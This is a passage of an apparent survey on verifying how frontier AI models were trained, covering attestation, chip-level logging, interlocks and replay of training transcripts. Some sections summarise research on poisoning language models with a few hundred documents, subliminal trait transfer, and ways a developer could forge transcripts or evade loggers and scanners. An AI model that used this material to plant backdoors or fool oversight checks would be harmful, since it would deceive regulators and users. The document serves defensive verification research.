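*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) uses no hardware attestation, but its list of training claims is more thorough than most. The list covers the data's origin and sampling, the code version, the software libraries, the hyperparameters and random seeds, the accelerator type, and the start and end times. The developer signs the list and binds it to the hash of the model file, so nobody can attach the claims to a different model. In the terms of the example certificate, every line is a declaration. The signature makes the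 developer accountable for false claims but is not evidence that the claims are true. The proposal is mainly for companies that download models from strangers. An automatic gate would check the claims and admit, quarantine or block the model. In March 2026 the proposal was still a plan, with no measurements of its overhead.

A neutral party could also run the training itself. In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026), the developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings to a platform, which trains the model, hashes everything and signs the record. The platform uses no TEE, and the verifier has to trust its operator, which the paper suggests could be a government consumer-protection agency. This might work for small models in regulated industries, but a frontier developer is very unlikely to hand its data and methods to an outside operator.

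Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, rely mostly on mathematics. Their software computes a quick fingerprint of the weights after every update, adds it to a chain of hashes, and occasionally repeats a randomly chosen step to check the recorded result. For the largest model they tested, with 2 billion weights, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. The software also lets a verifier test whether a particular piece of text was in the training data or absent from it. But the developer runs the software, and the practical version protects it only by scrambling its code so that it is hard to imitate or alter. Running it in a TEE would be more convincing.

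| System | What the verifier trusts | Largest published test | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICert | The cloud provider and the tool | Fine-tuning, proof of concept | No figure |
| EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute | Intel, NVIDIA and the tool | MindEye 2 pipeline | 10% of compute, by the company's account |
| Atlas | Intel and the operator of the public log | Fine-tuning BERT and a search-ranking model | Under 8% |
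| Signed pipeline claims | The developer | None yet | Not yet measured |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator | Tables and images, small models | Negligible |
| Training Witnesses | Scrambled software, plus repeated steps | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time |

Nothing in the table comes near the scale of a frontier pretraining run, which takes thousands of GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists one problem of scale as an open question. When developers split a model across many chips, only some of the chips receive the training text, and the others receive intermediate results. A certificate from one server can show which text entered that server, but the finished weights also depend on gradients from hundreds of others. If an unattested server could join the run, it could contribute gradients from data that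 appears on no list. To prevent this, every server would have to check the attestation of every server it exchanges results with and reject any that fail.

### Checking an untrusted GPU

Many GPUs have no TEE, including NVIDIA's A100, which developers used to train many earlier large models. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose having a CPU with a TEE check the work of such GPUs.

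The design applies to differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. In each step, the system caps the gradient of every example, averages the capped gradients, and adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company that has promised privacy has a motive to skip it.

The TEE holds the official copy of the weights, decides which examples belong to each batch, and generates the noise. The GPU calculates the averaged gradient and sends it to the TEE. The TEE waits until it has the gradient before secretly deciding at random whether to check it, with a 10% chance of doing so. To check, it repeats the calculation from the same data and weights and compares the results. If they disagree, the run ends without a certificate. Because the TEE chooses each batch and repeats the work from the dataset, a passed check also links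 that data to that update.

If M steps on the GPU are dishonest and the TEE checks each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p at 0.1, that is 99.5% for 50 dishonest steps but only 65% for ten. Ge and colleagues therefore tested what an attacker could gain from a few dishonest steps, using three attacks that push the private model towards one trained without privacy. Up to 50 dishonest steps improved quality by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth. They found no measurable extra leakage about who was in the data. They don't claim to have tried every attack, and their worst-case formula allows a much larger loss of privacy if an attacker concentrates on a single person.

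Honest CPU and GPU calculations also disagree slightly, because the two round numbers differently and add them up in a different order. The TEE has to tolerate small differences, so a dishonest GPU could make many small changes that each stay within the tolerance. To limit this, Ge and colleagues have the TEE add up the differences and stop the run when the total grows too large. In their example, the tolerance lowers the chance of catching 40 dishonest steps from 98.5% to 95.8%. The thresholds also need recalibration for each combination of GPU and CPU software.

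The overhead was 4.4% to 14.9% compared with ordinary private training on a GPU. Training entirely inside the CPU's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long. These figures come from fine-tuning language models with a few hundred million weights, and I don't expect them to carry over to large ones. A CPU that is about eight times slower and checks a tenth of the steps is already busy for most of the run. On a large model, a modern GPU outpaces a CPU by far more, so the CPU could check only a small fraction of the steps.

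Private training also helps the checker, because its cap limits how far any one step can move the model. Ge and colleagues measured gains in quality and leaks about individuals, but they did not test whether a few dishonest steps could plant a backdoor, which is the bigger concern for ordinary training.

### The same program can do different things

A general training program reads a settings file that specifies which data to load, how long to train and often which further code to run, so its own code does not show what it did. If the program is an interpreter such as Python, its hash reveals almost nothing about the training run, because the scripts it runs determine what it does.

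AIBoMGen lets users upload data and parameters but not run their own code. Vandendriessche and colleagues explain that anyone who could run arbitrary code on the machine could bypass or falsify the record. As a result, the platform supports only a few approved kinds of training, on tables and images. Frontier developers change their training code all the time, so a verifier would have to keep approving new versions, or hash every script and settings file and review them afterwards.

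Flaws in approved code are harder to deal with. Specially made input can exploit a programming error to make the program run its instructions in an order its developers never intended. The code in memory stays the same, so its hash still matches. On a GPU system, the CPU program chooses which kernel to launch and with how many threads. Someone who tampers with that choice can make the GPU run a different kernel that is also genuine and approved.

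Control-flow attestation is meant to catch this. The verifier works out in advance every path the program may legitimately take through its code. A monitor records the path the program takes as it runs, and the verifier checks it against the allowed paths. Researchers have done this for CPU programs for years. *WarpGuard*, by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, extends it to programs that use a GPU. Recording each of the thousands of threads a GPU runs at once would produce far too much data, so WarpGuard records one entry for each group of 32 threads, which normally execute the same instruction together. It also records every kernel launch and checks it against a list of the kernels and thread counts allowed at that point in the CPU program.

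The WarpGuard paper reports tests on a small computer for robots, using benchmark programs and eight inference workloads. The system detected a published attack that hijacks a GPU kernel, with overhead the paper calls moderate. These tests are very different from training on thousands of data-centre GPUs. WarpGuard assumes that the operating system, the GPU driver and the monitor are trustworthy, which is sensible if the attacker is an outsider. If the prover owns the machine, the verifier would first have to attest all three inside a TEE.

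If that worked, a verifier would learn which kernels ran and in what order. The verifier could then infer a good deal about the type of work, because training includes calculations, such as updating the weights, that ordinary inference lacks. The verifier would learn almost nothing more about the data, because training on a medical textbook runs the same kernels in the same order as training on a manual for making weapons.

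### What a hash leaves open

For the data, the verifier depends on the hashes in the certificate, which identify the files but don't show what they contain. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry group that writes standards for tracing the origin of media, recommends storing a dataset's hash so that users can tell whether someone has tampered with the data since. If the dataset already contained harmful documents when the developer calculated the hash, the hash will still match.

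Hashes are also poor search tools. If a regulator bans a list of documents and publishes their hashes, a developer can add a space to each document and change its hash entirely. A search for the published hashes would then find nothing. The queries in Training Witnesses work better because they can find a fragment inside a longer text, but they would still miss a paraphrase.

*Datasig* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, gives similar datasets similar fingerprints. Its method, MinHash, cuts a dataset into small pieces, applies many hash functions to every piece, and keeps the smallest result from each function. Two datasets with most of their pieces in common will share most of these values, so a verifier can estimate their overlap without seeing either one. This helps show that a dataset is roughly the one declared, or that it contains much of a forbidden collection, but it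 doesn't help find a handful of bad documents in a very large dataset.

A verifier could go further and have a program read the data inside the TEE. Petrie and Aarne suggest automated checks that would sign a statement that the workload passed, without revealing its details. The certificate might then include a line such as "filter program 3f9c… found no matches in dataset b816…". That is much better evidence than the developer's own description, but it is only as informative as the filter. Recent experiments suggest that some of the most important properties of a dataset may be undetectable by any filter.

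### Poisoned documents and hidden traits

An attacker may need about the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one, rather than a fixed share of the training data as was once assumed, so larger models may not be safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included documents teaching the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, these made up roughly 0.00016% of the text. Smaller experiments with fine-tuning showed a similar pattern.

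Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 250 documents might not be enough to plant a subtle one in a frontier model. Still, the result undermines any rule that only requires a verifier to confirm some percentage of the training text. If a verifier confirmed 99.999% of the largest model's text, the rest could hold the poisoned documents six times over. A MinHash fingerprint with 1,000 values would most likely be identical with and without them.

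In this case the poisoned documents look strange to a reader who finds them, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that training data can pass on a trait without any visible sign of it. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write long lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the model the teacher was made from, on these lists. The student named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers, its students gave such answers about 10% of the time, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

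The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If both models start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher. The trait therefore seems to be carried by patterns specific to that family of models, not by the meaning of the text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) turned the effect into a poisoning attack on more ordinary datasets. Having a different model paraphrase every sample did not remove the effect, and they concluded that defenders should examine the trained model as well as the data.

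These results mean that a verifier with a true and complete certificate can know exactly which bytes trained a model without knowing what the model learned. The developer may not know either, because much pretraining text comes from the open internet, where an outsider can plant documents. An honest developer could then sign an accurate certificate for a model with a backdoor.

The record remains useful, partly because it shows where the data came from. Developers now train models on a lot of text written by other models. Reading this text may not reveal a hidden trait, but a chain of certificates like the one in Atlas could show which model wrote it and whether that model shares its starting weights with the new one. If it does, the verifier would have good reason to examine both models equally closely. The developer would also have to generate the data on attested machines, because otherwise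 the verifier would have only the developer's claim about which model wrote it.

A certificate also helps when someone discovers a problem later. If users find a phrase that makes a model misbehave, investigators can search the certified data for it, find the documents responsible, and check which other models were trained on the same files. The developer has to keep the data for this to work, because a hash of the data can't be searched. The text that trained the 13-billion-weight model would fit on one ordinary disk, so requiring developers to keep their training text would cost them very little.

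## How could a chip keep its own record of a training run?

A training certificate is only as reliable as the program that writes it, but a log kept by the chip would not depend on the training program. The chip's firmware would save traces of whatever the chip was computing, and the developer could not switch off the logging or edit the log.

### Snapshots at random moments

Later designs for on-chip logging draw on the one that Shavit proposed in 2023. Every accelerator would run special firmware that works like this:

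1. At each tick of the chip's clock, there is a tiny chance that the firmware interrupts the chip and freezes its work.
2. The firmware sends a copy of the chip's current shard of the weights to the host CPU, which saves it in the developer's own storage.
3. The firmware calculates a hash of the same shard.
4. The firmware writes the hash to a part of the chip's permanent memory that nothing else can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash with the chip's secret key and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
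5. The chip resumes its work. If the hash went to a server, the chip first waits for the server to confirm receipt.

The developer keeps a snapshot of a shard of the weights, and the verifier holds only its hash. If the verifier later asks for the shard, the developer must produce a copy that matches the hash. Storing the hash on the chip suits data centres with no outside connection, but someone then has to visit the chip to collect it.

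The interrupts that trigger snapshots have to come at random times because the developer controls the rest of the machine. A developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load innocuous weights into the chip's memory beforehand.

The developer must also be unable to replace the firmware. Secure boot already restricts a chip to firmware that its maker has signed, so the maker would have to refuse to sign versions that don't log. The attestation report would then show the verifier which version the chip had loaded. NVIDIA has previously used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs.

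### What one shard can show

Shavit points out that even if every number in a shard were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so two unrelated runs will not produce the same one by chance. The hyperparameters, the random seed and the exact order of the training data also almost completely determine a shard. A developer who reports a false run instead of the true one therefore has to explain a shard that the false run would not have produced.

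The developer accounts for a training run with a training transcript, which contains the hyperparameters, the seed, the batches of data in training order, and a series of checkpoints. The developer keeps the transcript and at first gives the verifier only its hashes. When the verifier wants to check a snapshot, the developer loads the saved shard and the transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trust. The cluster confirms that the shard and transcript match their hashes, then repeats parts of the training to check whether they produce the recorded result.

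Small differences between chips build up, so repeating the training never gives exactly the same weights, and their hash would not match the one on the chip. The developer therefore has to keep the snapshot as well as its hash, so that the cluster can measure how close the two sets of weights are. Researchers do not yet know whether this comparison would expose a carefully forged transcript.

The developer would also need a transcript for every small run on a monitored chip, because a shard from a frontier model looks much the same as one from a student's experiment. Without the transcript, the verifier cannot tell them apart.

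### How many snapshots a run leaves behind

Shavit assumes that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. A chip is equally likely to take a snapshot at any moment, so the probability that it takes none in T days is e^(−fT), where f is the average number of snapshots per day. With f at 0.1 and T at 30, this is e^(−3), or about 5%, so a chip that trained for 30 days has about a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from the run. After one week the chance is about 50%.

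A verifier is much more likely to find a snapshot if it can inspect every chip in a run. If ten chips each train for 30 days, the chance that none of them takes a snapshot is about one in ten trillion. The expected number of snapshots depends only on the total chip-days, so a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3,640 H100-days, would leave about 364 snapshots whether it used ten chips for a year or 120 chips for a month. The 95% figure for a single chip matters mainly if the verifier can inspect only a few chips.

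A single transcript also has to match every snapshot from the run. A cluster of 3,200 H100s would produce about 320 snapshots a day, each from a random moment and most from different chips, and a false transcript would have to match them all.

### The problems left open

The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and different training programs put them in different places. Shavit suggests that the firmware could log the region the developer names, along with the compiled code on the chip. An inspector could then work out from the code whether that region held the weights. A stricter method would let the chip run only code that a trusted server had checked and signed, much as iPhones run only signed apps. That would be a heavy burden on researchers who change their code several times a day.

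The firmware would also have to recognise training. Accelerators do other large calculations, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to tell these apart from training. Until someone finds a way, the developer would have to exempt some chips from logging, and the verifier would learn only about the rest. Inference is easier because the chip holds a finished model's weights, which the firmware can also snapshot. Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, since the model spends much of the run generating answers for the system to score.

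Measurements from outside the chip might help with this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment with one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. A current probe on the GPU's power supply took about 200,000 readings a second. The verifier compares these with the workload the operator declared, and with earlier reference readings from the same hardware running permitted workloads. The researchers tested an operator who secretly trains a model while the verifier is taking the reference readings. They did not test one who adapts its workload to fool the detector, as an operator with something to hide would.

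Another problem is that a chip has to pause while it copies a snapshot. The chips in a training cluster work in step, so the others may have to wait. Shavit warns that this could become expensive but gives no figure. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and copying all of it to the host CPU takes roughly 1.5 seconds. If the whole cluster waits each time, 3,200 chips taking 320 snapshots a day would lose eight minutes, or about half a percent of the day. A cluster of 100,000 chips would take 10,000 snapshots a day and lose about four hours. The real loss would be smaller, because the weights fill only part of the memory and a chip with spare memory could store the copy and send it later. A large cluster could also take snapshots less often, but most chips would then hold none, which would weaken an inspection based on a sample of chips.

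Finally, chip makers have already signed firmware that does not log, and a developer could go back to it unless the chip has rollback protection, which blocks any version older than the newest the chip has loaded. A developer could also delay installing the logging firmware until shortly before an inspection, so the chip would have to attest to its firmware when the monitoring period begins. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and Shavit doubts that governments could find all of them.

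### Storing the transcript

The hashes take up almost no space, but the transcript can be very large. For example, a model with a trillion weights might need 2 TB for the weights and another 8 TB for the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, which are needed to continue the run accurately. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour for 100 days, the checkpoints take up 24,000 TB. At $50 a terabyte, storing them would cost about $1.2 million, a small part of the cost of a frontier run. But the developer would also have to protect thousands of complete copies of its most valuable secret, the model weights.

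*SciCheck* (2026), a software scheme for checking scientists' training runs, reduces the storage needed by choosing what to check during training. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer combines the hashes of all the checkpoints into one hash and publishes it. A random draw then picks which segments to repeat later, and the developer deletes the other checkpoints. The disk never holds more than one pass's checkpoints plus those for the chosen segments. Frontier pretraining often involves roughly one pass through the data, so a developer would have to divide the run into shorter periods for this to help.

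Some checks need more detail than checkpoints provide. To examine a single training step, a verifier might want the intermediate results of every layer of the model. The storage for such a log grows with the number of layers times the number of steps (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See*). Their system, AFTUNE, groups layers and steps into blocks and records only the values that enter and leave each block. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, a verifier can recompute everything inside a block from these records.

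Even so, the logs are large. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AFTUNE slows training by 11–36% and stores 179–304 GB for every 2,048 training samples on a model with 14 billion weights. At that rate, one pass through 40,000 customer conversations would produce 3.5–6 TB of logs. This is manageable for fine-tuning but not for pretraining on trillions of words.

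Recording now and checking later lets the verifier repeat only a sample of the work. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, and would not require trust in any chip maker. But when Xia and colleagues measured one system for proving fine-tuning steps, the proof took between 5,000 and 11,000 times as long as the step itself.

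### A separate processor beside the accelerator

Shavit relies on the accelerator's own firmware, which is secret and which only the maker can change. Another approach is to add a second, simpler processor to watch the accelerator. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early sketch of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describes an auxiliary processor that decides whether a computation complies with agreed rules, and an "interlock" that instructions would have to pass through to reach the accelerator.

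Petrie and Aarne worked out the technical options in 2025 for ARIA, a British research agency. Their design combines a guarantee processor, which collects and checks data from the accelerator, with a secure enclosure, which reveals or responds to physical tampering. The guarantee processor can be small and slow, so its designers could publish the full design without revealing the accelerator maker's secrets, and rival parties could examine it for hidden functions. The processor could also check locally whether the work followed the rules and sign a statement if it did, so the log need not leave the machine.

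Petrie and Aarne consider several places to put it, including parts that already contain a programmable processor.

| Location | What it could reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small control processors on the AI chip | Nearly everything, including the memory | The maker has to write and sign the firmware, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| The accelerator's memory chips | The weights and other data, as they change | Today's memory chips have little or no processing power of their own |
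| The network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Large operators have their own network hardware and would have to replace it |
| The server's management module | Information such as power use | It is not on the main data path, so false readings are easier to feed to it |

In one proposal, the preferred location for the guarantee processor is the network card, because companies other than the chipmaker can make the card and fit it to existing servers. All data entering or leaving the server through the card would have to pass through the guarantee processor, so the card would act as an interlock. The accelerator itself could remain a black box. The location also helps because a single accelerator in a training run appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, while the flow of data between accelerators shows that they are working on one model.

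The interlock could also record which chips belong to the same run, which NVIDIA's signed reports don't show. Before a job starts, the developer would declare which chips need to communicate. Each guarantee processor would create a key to encrypt its outgoing data and give that key only to the chips on the list. Other chips could not read the data, and the record of the keys would show how the cluster was connected. But a network card handles only traffic between servers. GPUs in the same server, or in one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, exchange most of their data over NVLink, so a run confined to one such server or rack would largely bypass the interlock unless NVLink had one too. An NVLink interlock would be harder to build, because each H100 can exchange about 900 GB per second over NVLink, compared with about 100 GB per second for a fast network card.

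### Logging kernels and network traffic

Snapshots show a chip's state at a few moments. A log of every kernel the chip ran would help show what happened between them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels per second and that describing each one takes about 1 KB, so each chip would log about 10 KB per second. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB per second, and a million chips would produce 10 GB per second.

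Checking the log is harder than storing it. Over 100 days, one chip would produce only 86 GB of log, which fits on a cheap disk. The whole cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 8.6 petabytes, about a third as much as the hourly checkpoints in the earlier example. But no single guarantee processor could hold the whole cluster's log during the run, so the processors would have to split the checking and summarise their results, in a way that depends on the rule being checked. Petrie and Aarne work out one case in detail, a running count of the operations that contributed to a model.

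Network traffic is far too large to store in full, so a logging device would have to save hashes or samples. If each of the 100,000 chips sent 100 GB per second through its network card, the cluster would generate ten million times as much traffic as kernel log data. Baker and colleagues propose taps that record random samples of everything that enters or leaves the accelerators. They expect that tapping a chip's connections to its memory or to neighbouring chips would be very difficult. Taps between servers are easier to install because the data moves more slowly and the equipment is more standardised, but they reveal less about the computation.

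*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) moves the logging to the edge of the data centre. A device there would hash all the traffic going in and out, and the developer would keep the original data in case the verifier asked for it. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one. The developer and the verifier could each observe the device's signals through optical splitters, so they would not need to trust the same processor. The scheme is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from leaving through the monitored cables. It would not stop the run itself, and someone would have to guard the building against other ways of getting the results out.

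### Declaring the computation

A kernel log can be hard to interpret because it records thousands of small operations but not their purpose. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare their computations in a standard form, as a compute graph, which lists operations such as matrix multiplications and transfers between chips. The graph also shows which results each operation uses, and so how every piece of data was produced.

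With a static declaration, the developer provides the whole graph before the job starts. The guarantee processor can check the graph against the rules, then confirm that the chip runs what the developer declared. This works when the same operations happen in the same order regardless of the data. It fails for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to different parts of the model depending on its content, so the developer cannot list the operations in advance.

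With a dynamic declaration, the developer's software reports each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor checks the report, adds it to the log and periodically tests the growing graph of operations against the rules. This method can handle any program, but the processor may detect a violation only after it has begun. That delay is acceptable for a verifier who wants evidence about past training.

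In both cases, the developer could declare one operation and run another. If both sides trust the accelerator to follow its instructions, the guarantee processor only has to read the kernels sent to the accelerator. Otherwise it can recalculate a random part of each result and compare that with the accelerator's output. The designers want the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, enough to check the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units.

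Because developers may not want to declare anything, Petrie and Aarne also consider programs that scan ordinary logs for signs of forbidden work. A developer who knows how the scanner works can adjust a job until it passes. But if the verifier keeps the old logs, it can scan them again later with a better program, perhaps a language model running on the developer's premises so that nothing leaks. A developer hiding forbidden work would then have to get past every future scanner as well as the current one.

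### The conflict with confidential computing

Logging a training run requires access to the accelerator's memory, which confidential computing is designed to block. NVIDIA lets devices from other companies read a GPU's memory directly, and a guarantee processor could use this to take snapshots, but Petrie and Aarne note that protected mode blocks this access. An interlock between the CPU and the GPU would receive only encrypted data.

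One way around this is to put the logger inside the protected area, where Shavit's firmware would already run and the chip's signed report would cover it. The firmware could send the snapshot through the encrypted channel, so that only the developer's virtual machine could read the weights, and release only the hash. This would slow training. NVIDIA gives the channel's speed on the H100 as roughly 4 GB per second, so copying 80 GB would take about 20 seconds, and a cluster of 100,000 chips that stopped for every snapshot would be idle for most of the day.

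The other way is to give the interlock the encryption keys, so it can read the data as it passes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would use the equivalent of 3% of its computing power, and that encrypting all its memory traffic would use about 11%. They also think NVIDIA may have to let outside devices into the protected area anyway, to make protected training across several servers efficient.

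### What exists at the end of 2026

Current accelerators already produce a lot of data about their own activity for their operators. O'Gara and colleagues list NVIDIA tools that show operators how a cluster is connected and how it is running. They doubt that a regulator could rely on these tools, because tampering with them might be cheap and data centres mix equipment from several suppliers. No maker appears to have announced firmware that takes weight snapshots or signs a history of the kernels a chip has run.

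Most of the prototypes cover only one piece of the problem. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail, and the H200 experiment measures current in a similar way. Liu and Sharma's software is the closest of the working systems to a complete training log. In their tests, it repeated only 1% of the updates and still almost always detected changes to the training data that were large enough for effective poisoning. But their largest test used two GPUs, and the chip itself does not produce the record.

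Work on the interlock is less advanced. In November 2026 Xia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published design for hardware that fingerprints a model's data as it travels through the network. Cankaya and colleagues had estimated that a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they had not built it, and they left taps inside the cluster to a later paper.

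New hardware would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to build a guarantee processor into their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the makers started now, logging chips would replace older chips in frontier training between 2030 and 2034. A firmware update could come much sooner, but it would depend on the security of chips not designed for this purpose.

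Developers could start keeping transcripts without any new hardware. In 2023, Shavit suggested that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs and help check one another's. These transcripts would not show that a company had trained nothing else. But a company that publishes its hashes during a run can't rewrite the record after someone finds a problem with the model, and the transcripts would already exist when chips that can confirm them become available.

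## Can a checker tell a true training record from a forged one?

Developers write their own training transcripts, so a dishonest developer can forge one for a run that never took place. Verifiers mainly check for this by replay, which means repeating selected parts of the recorded run and comparing the results with the record. Researchers first developed replay for disputes about stolen models. Checking a developer's claims about its own training is harder, and nobody has yet shown that replay can do it reliably.

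### Repeating short stretches of training

Suppose someone steals a model and claims to have trained it. The thief and the owner hold identical weights, but only the owner knows the path that training took to reach them. As Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the owner can keep a log of this path and later use it as proof:

1. During training, the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps. It also records the settings and which examples went into each step.
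2. The verifier chooses pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k).
3. For each pair, the verifier loads W_i and trains for k steps on the recorded examples, which gives its own result, W′_(i+k).
4. The verifier accepts the stretch if the distance between W_(i+k) and W′_(i+k) is smaller than a tolerance, δ.

Before choosing the tolerance δ, the verifier measures how far an honest replay usually lands from the original and how far apart two complete runs of the same recipe end up when their random choices differ. The tolerance must be larger than the first distance and much smaller than the second.

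Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take a thief at least as much computation as training the model honestly. Each training step adds randomness that the thief doesn't know, and working backwards from the finished weights takes no less computation than training forwards. To save computation, their verifier replayed only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because they expected a forged log to contain some unusually large ones.

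### Why the replay never matches exactly

Different chips can get different results from the same calculation, partly because of rounding. If a computer keeps only three digits of every number, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change their results. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel lanes, and that different chips combine the partial sums in different orders. Chips also differ in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, how they treat numbers very close to zero, and how they draw random numbers.

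The differences are tiny in one step but build up over many, so a longer stretch needs a larger δ, which also makes it easier to forge. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, explain that the verifier cannot tune δ well because nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise spreads through training. They also found that replaying only the largest updates lets a forger influence which updates the verifier examines. Another group had already published forgeries that undercut the 2021 argument, though Fang and colleagues showed that stricter settings would stop those. Their own forgeries worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation the earlier ones needed. The team, which included all seven designers of the original scheme, concluded that a provably robust version would require a better theory of how training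 works.

Another approach is to remove the noise. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, using software that adds every sum in a fixed order and removes the other sources of variation in the same way. An auditor can replay any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits. The tolerance drops to zero, so a false result can no longer pass by falling within it. Exact replay could also simplify on-chip logging, because the verifier could compare the hash of the replayed weights with the hash from the chip, and the developer would no longer have to keep the snapshot.

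Fixing the order can keep the chip from working in the fastest way. *DASH* (2026) reports that a deterministic mode, which gives identical results only on the same kind of machine, can reduce training throughput by up to 37.9%. If that loss applied to all of a $250 million run, it would add about $150 million to the cost. The paper's scheduling method makes the slowest part of the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times faster. The paper also describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, so some developers may already accept much of this slowdown.

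### A forger who knows the true run

A company hiding a forbidden training run has two advantages over a model thief. It did the real run, so it has every checkpoint, batch and setting to work from. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than the run cost. Jia and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if it was cheaper than honest training, so their argument doesn't apply to this company.

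Shavit therefore defined a stricter problem, Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It writes the transcript T as M (the settings and random seed), D (the ordered data) and W (the checkpoints). The true run ends in the weights W_t. A protocol consists of R, the rules for how the prover trains and reports, and V, the verifier's test. The protocol has to satisfy three conditions:

- **It accepts the truth.** If T is the true transcript, Pr[V(T, W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ1, where δ1 is small.
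- **It is efficient.** V takes at most J units of time.
- **It is hard to fool.** Let A be any method that turns the true transcript into a false one whose data or settings differ by more than an agreed amount. No A that takes less than F units of time gets V to accept with a probability above 1 − δ2.

A useful protocol would have J far below the cost of the training run and F far above it. δ2 also has to be close to 1 for the third condition to mean much. If δ2 were 0.01, the condition would still allow a forger who succeeds 98% of the time. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter requirement for a related problem that concerns only the data. Its verifier has to reject any forgery with a probability well above one half.

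Choi and colleagues also distinguish two requirements for a protocol. Faithfulness means the verifier detects checkpoints that could not have come from the declared data. Uniqueness means the prover cannot find a different dataset that would have led to the same weights through honest training. Replay tests faithfulness, but a developer could train a forbidden model and a harmless one, then submit the harmless one's transcript, which could pass every replay. The chips' snapshots are meant to prevent this, because the transcript has to lead to weights that the chips held.

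The developer would then need a false history for the true weights. The simplest is to claim that the weights are the random starting point and that no training has happened yet. A replay can't disprove this, because the claimed history has no training steps to replay. The protocol therefore has to limit which histories count as legitimate.

### Fixing the starting point and the data

Shavit proposes that every run begin from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that a developer can't fake the starting point. The verifier runs the generator with the same seed and checks that it gets the same weights. This also prevents the developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last one ended. Choi and colleagues note that only testing whether the starting weights look random would leave a forger too much freedom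 to choose them.

The rule is awkward for the many developers who continue training an older model. Their runs don't start from random weights, so the verifier would also need the older model's transcript, and those of any models before it, back to a seeded start. If one transcript in the chain is missing, the verifier knows only what happened after it.

The other main remedy is to commit to the data and settings before training starts. The developer hashes them and the chip's firmware logs the hash, which proves that the commitment predates any later snapshot of the weights. A forger can search for data that would lead to weights it already has, but it can't do this in advance, because it doesn't know what the weights will be or when the chip will record them. Choi and colleagues found that fixing the data order this way ruled out the forged transcripts that other researchers had made for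 small models.

A commitment can be short even for a very large dataset. In Open-1B, a few random-number generators with fixed seeds determine the order of all the documents, and that order doesn't depend on how many machines share the work. A hash of the dataset and the seeds therefore commits the developer to the whole sequence.

The harder problem is that developers do not know in advance exactly what they will do. *SciCheck* observes that scientists usually settle on a procedure only after trying several. In its scheme, a scientist experiments freely and then posts a complete plan for each run that needs checking. The public ledger keeps both rejected and accepted attempts. A frontier developer would probably also have to file an amendment whenever it changed the data or settings during a run, and the verifier would have to decide how many amendments were too many.

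### Tests for what the model has just learned

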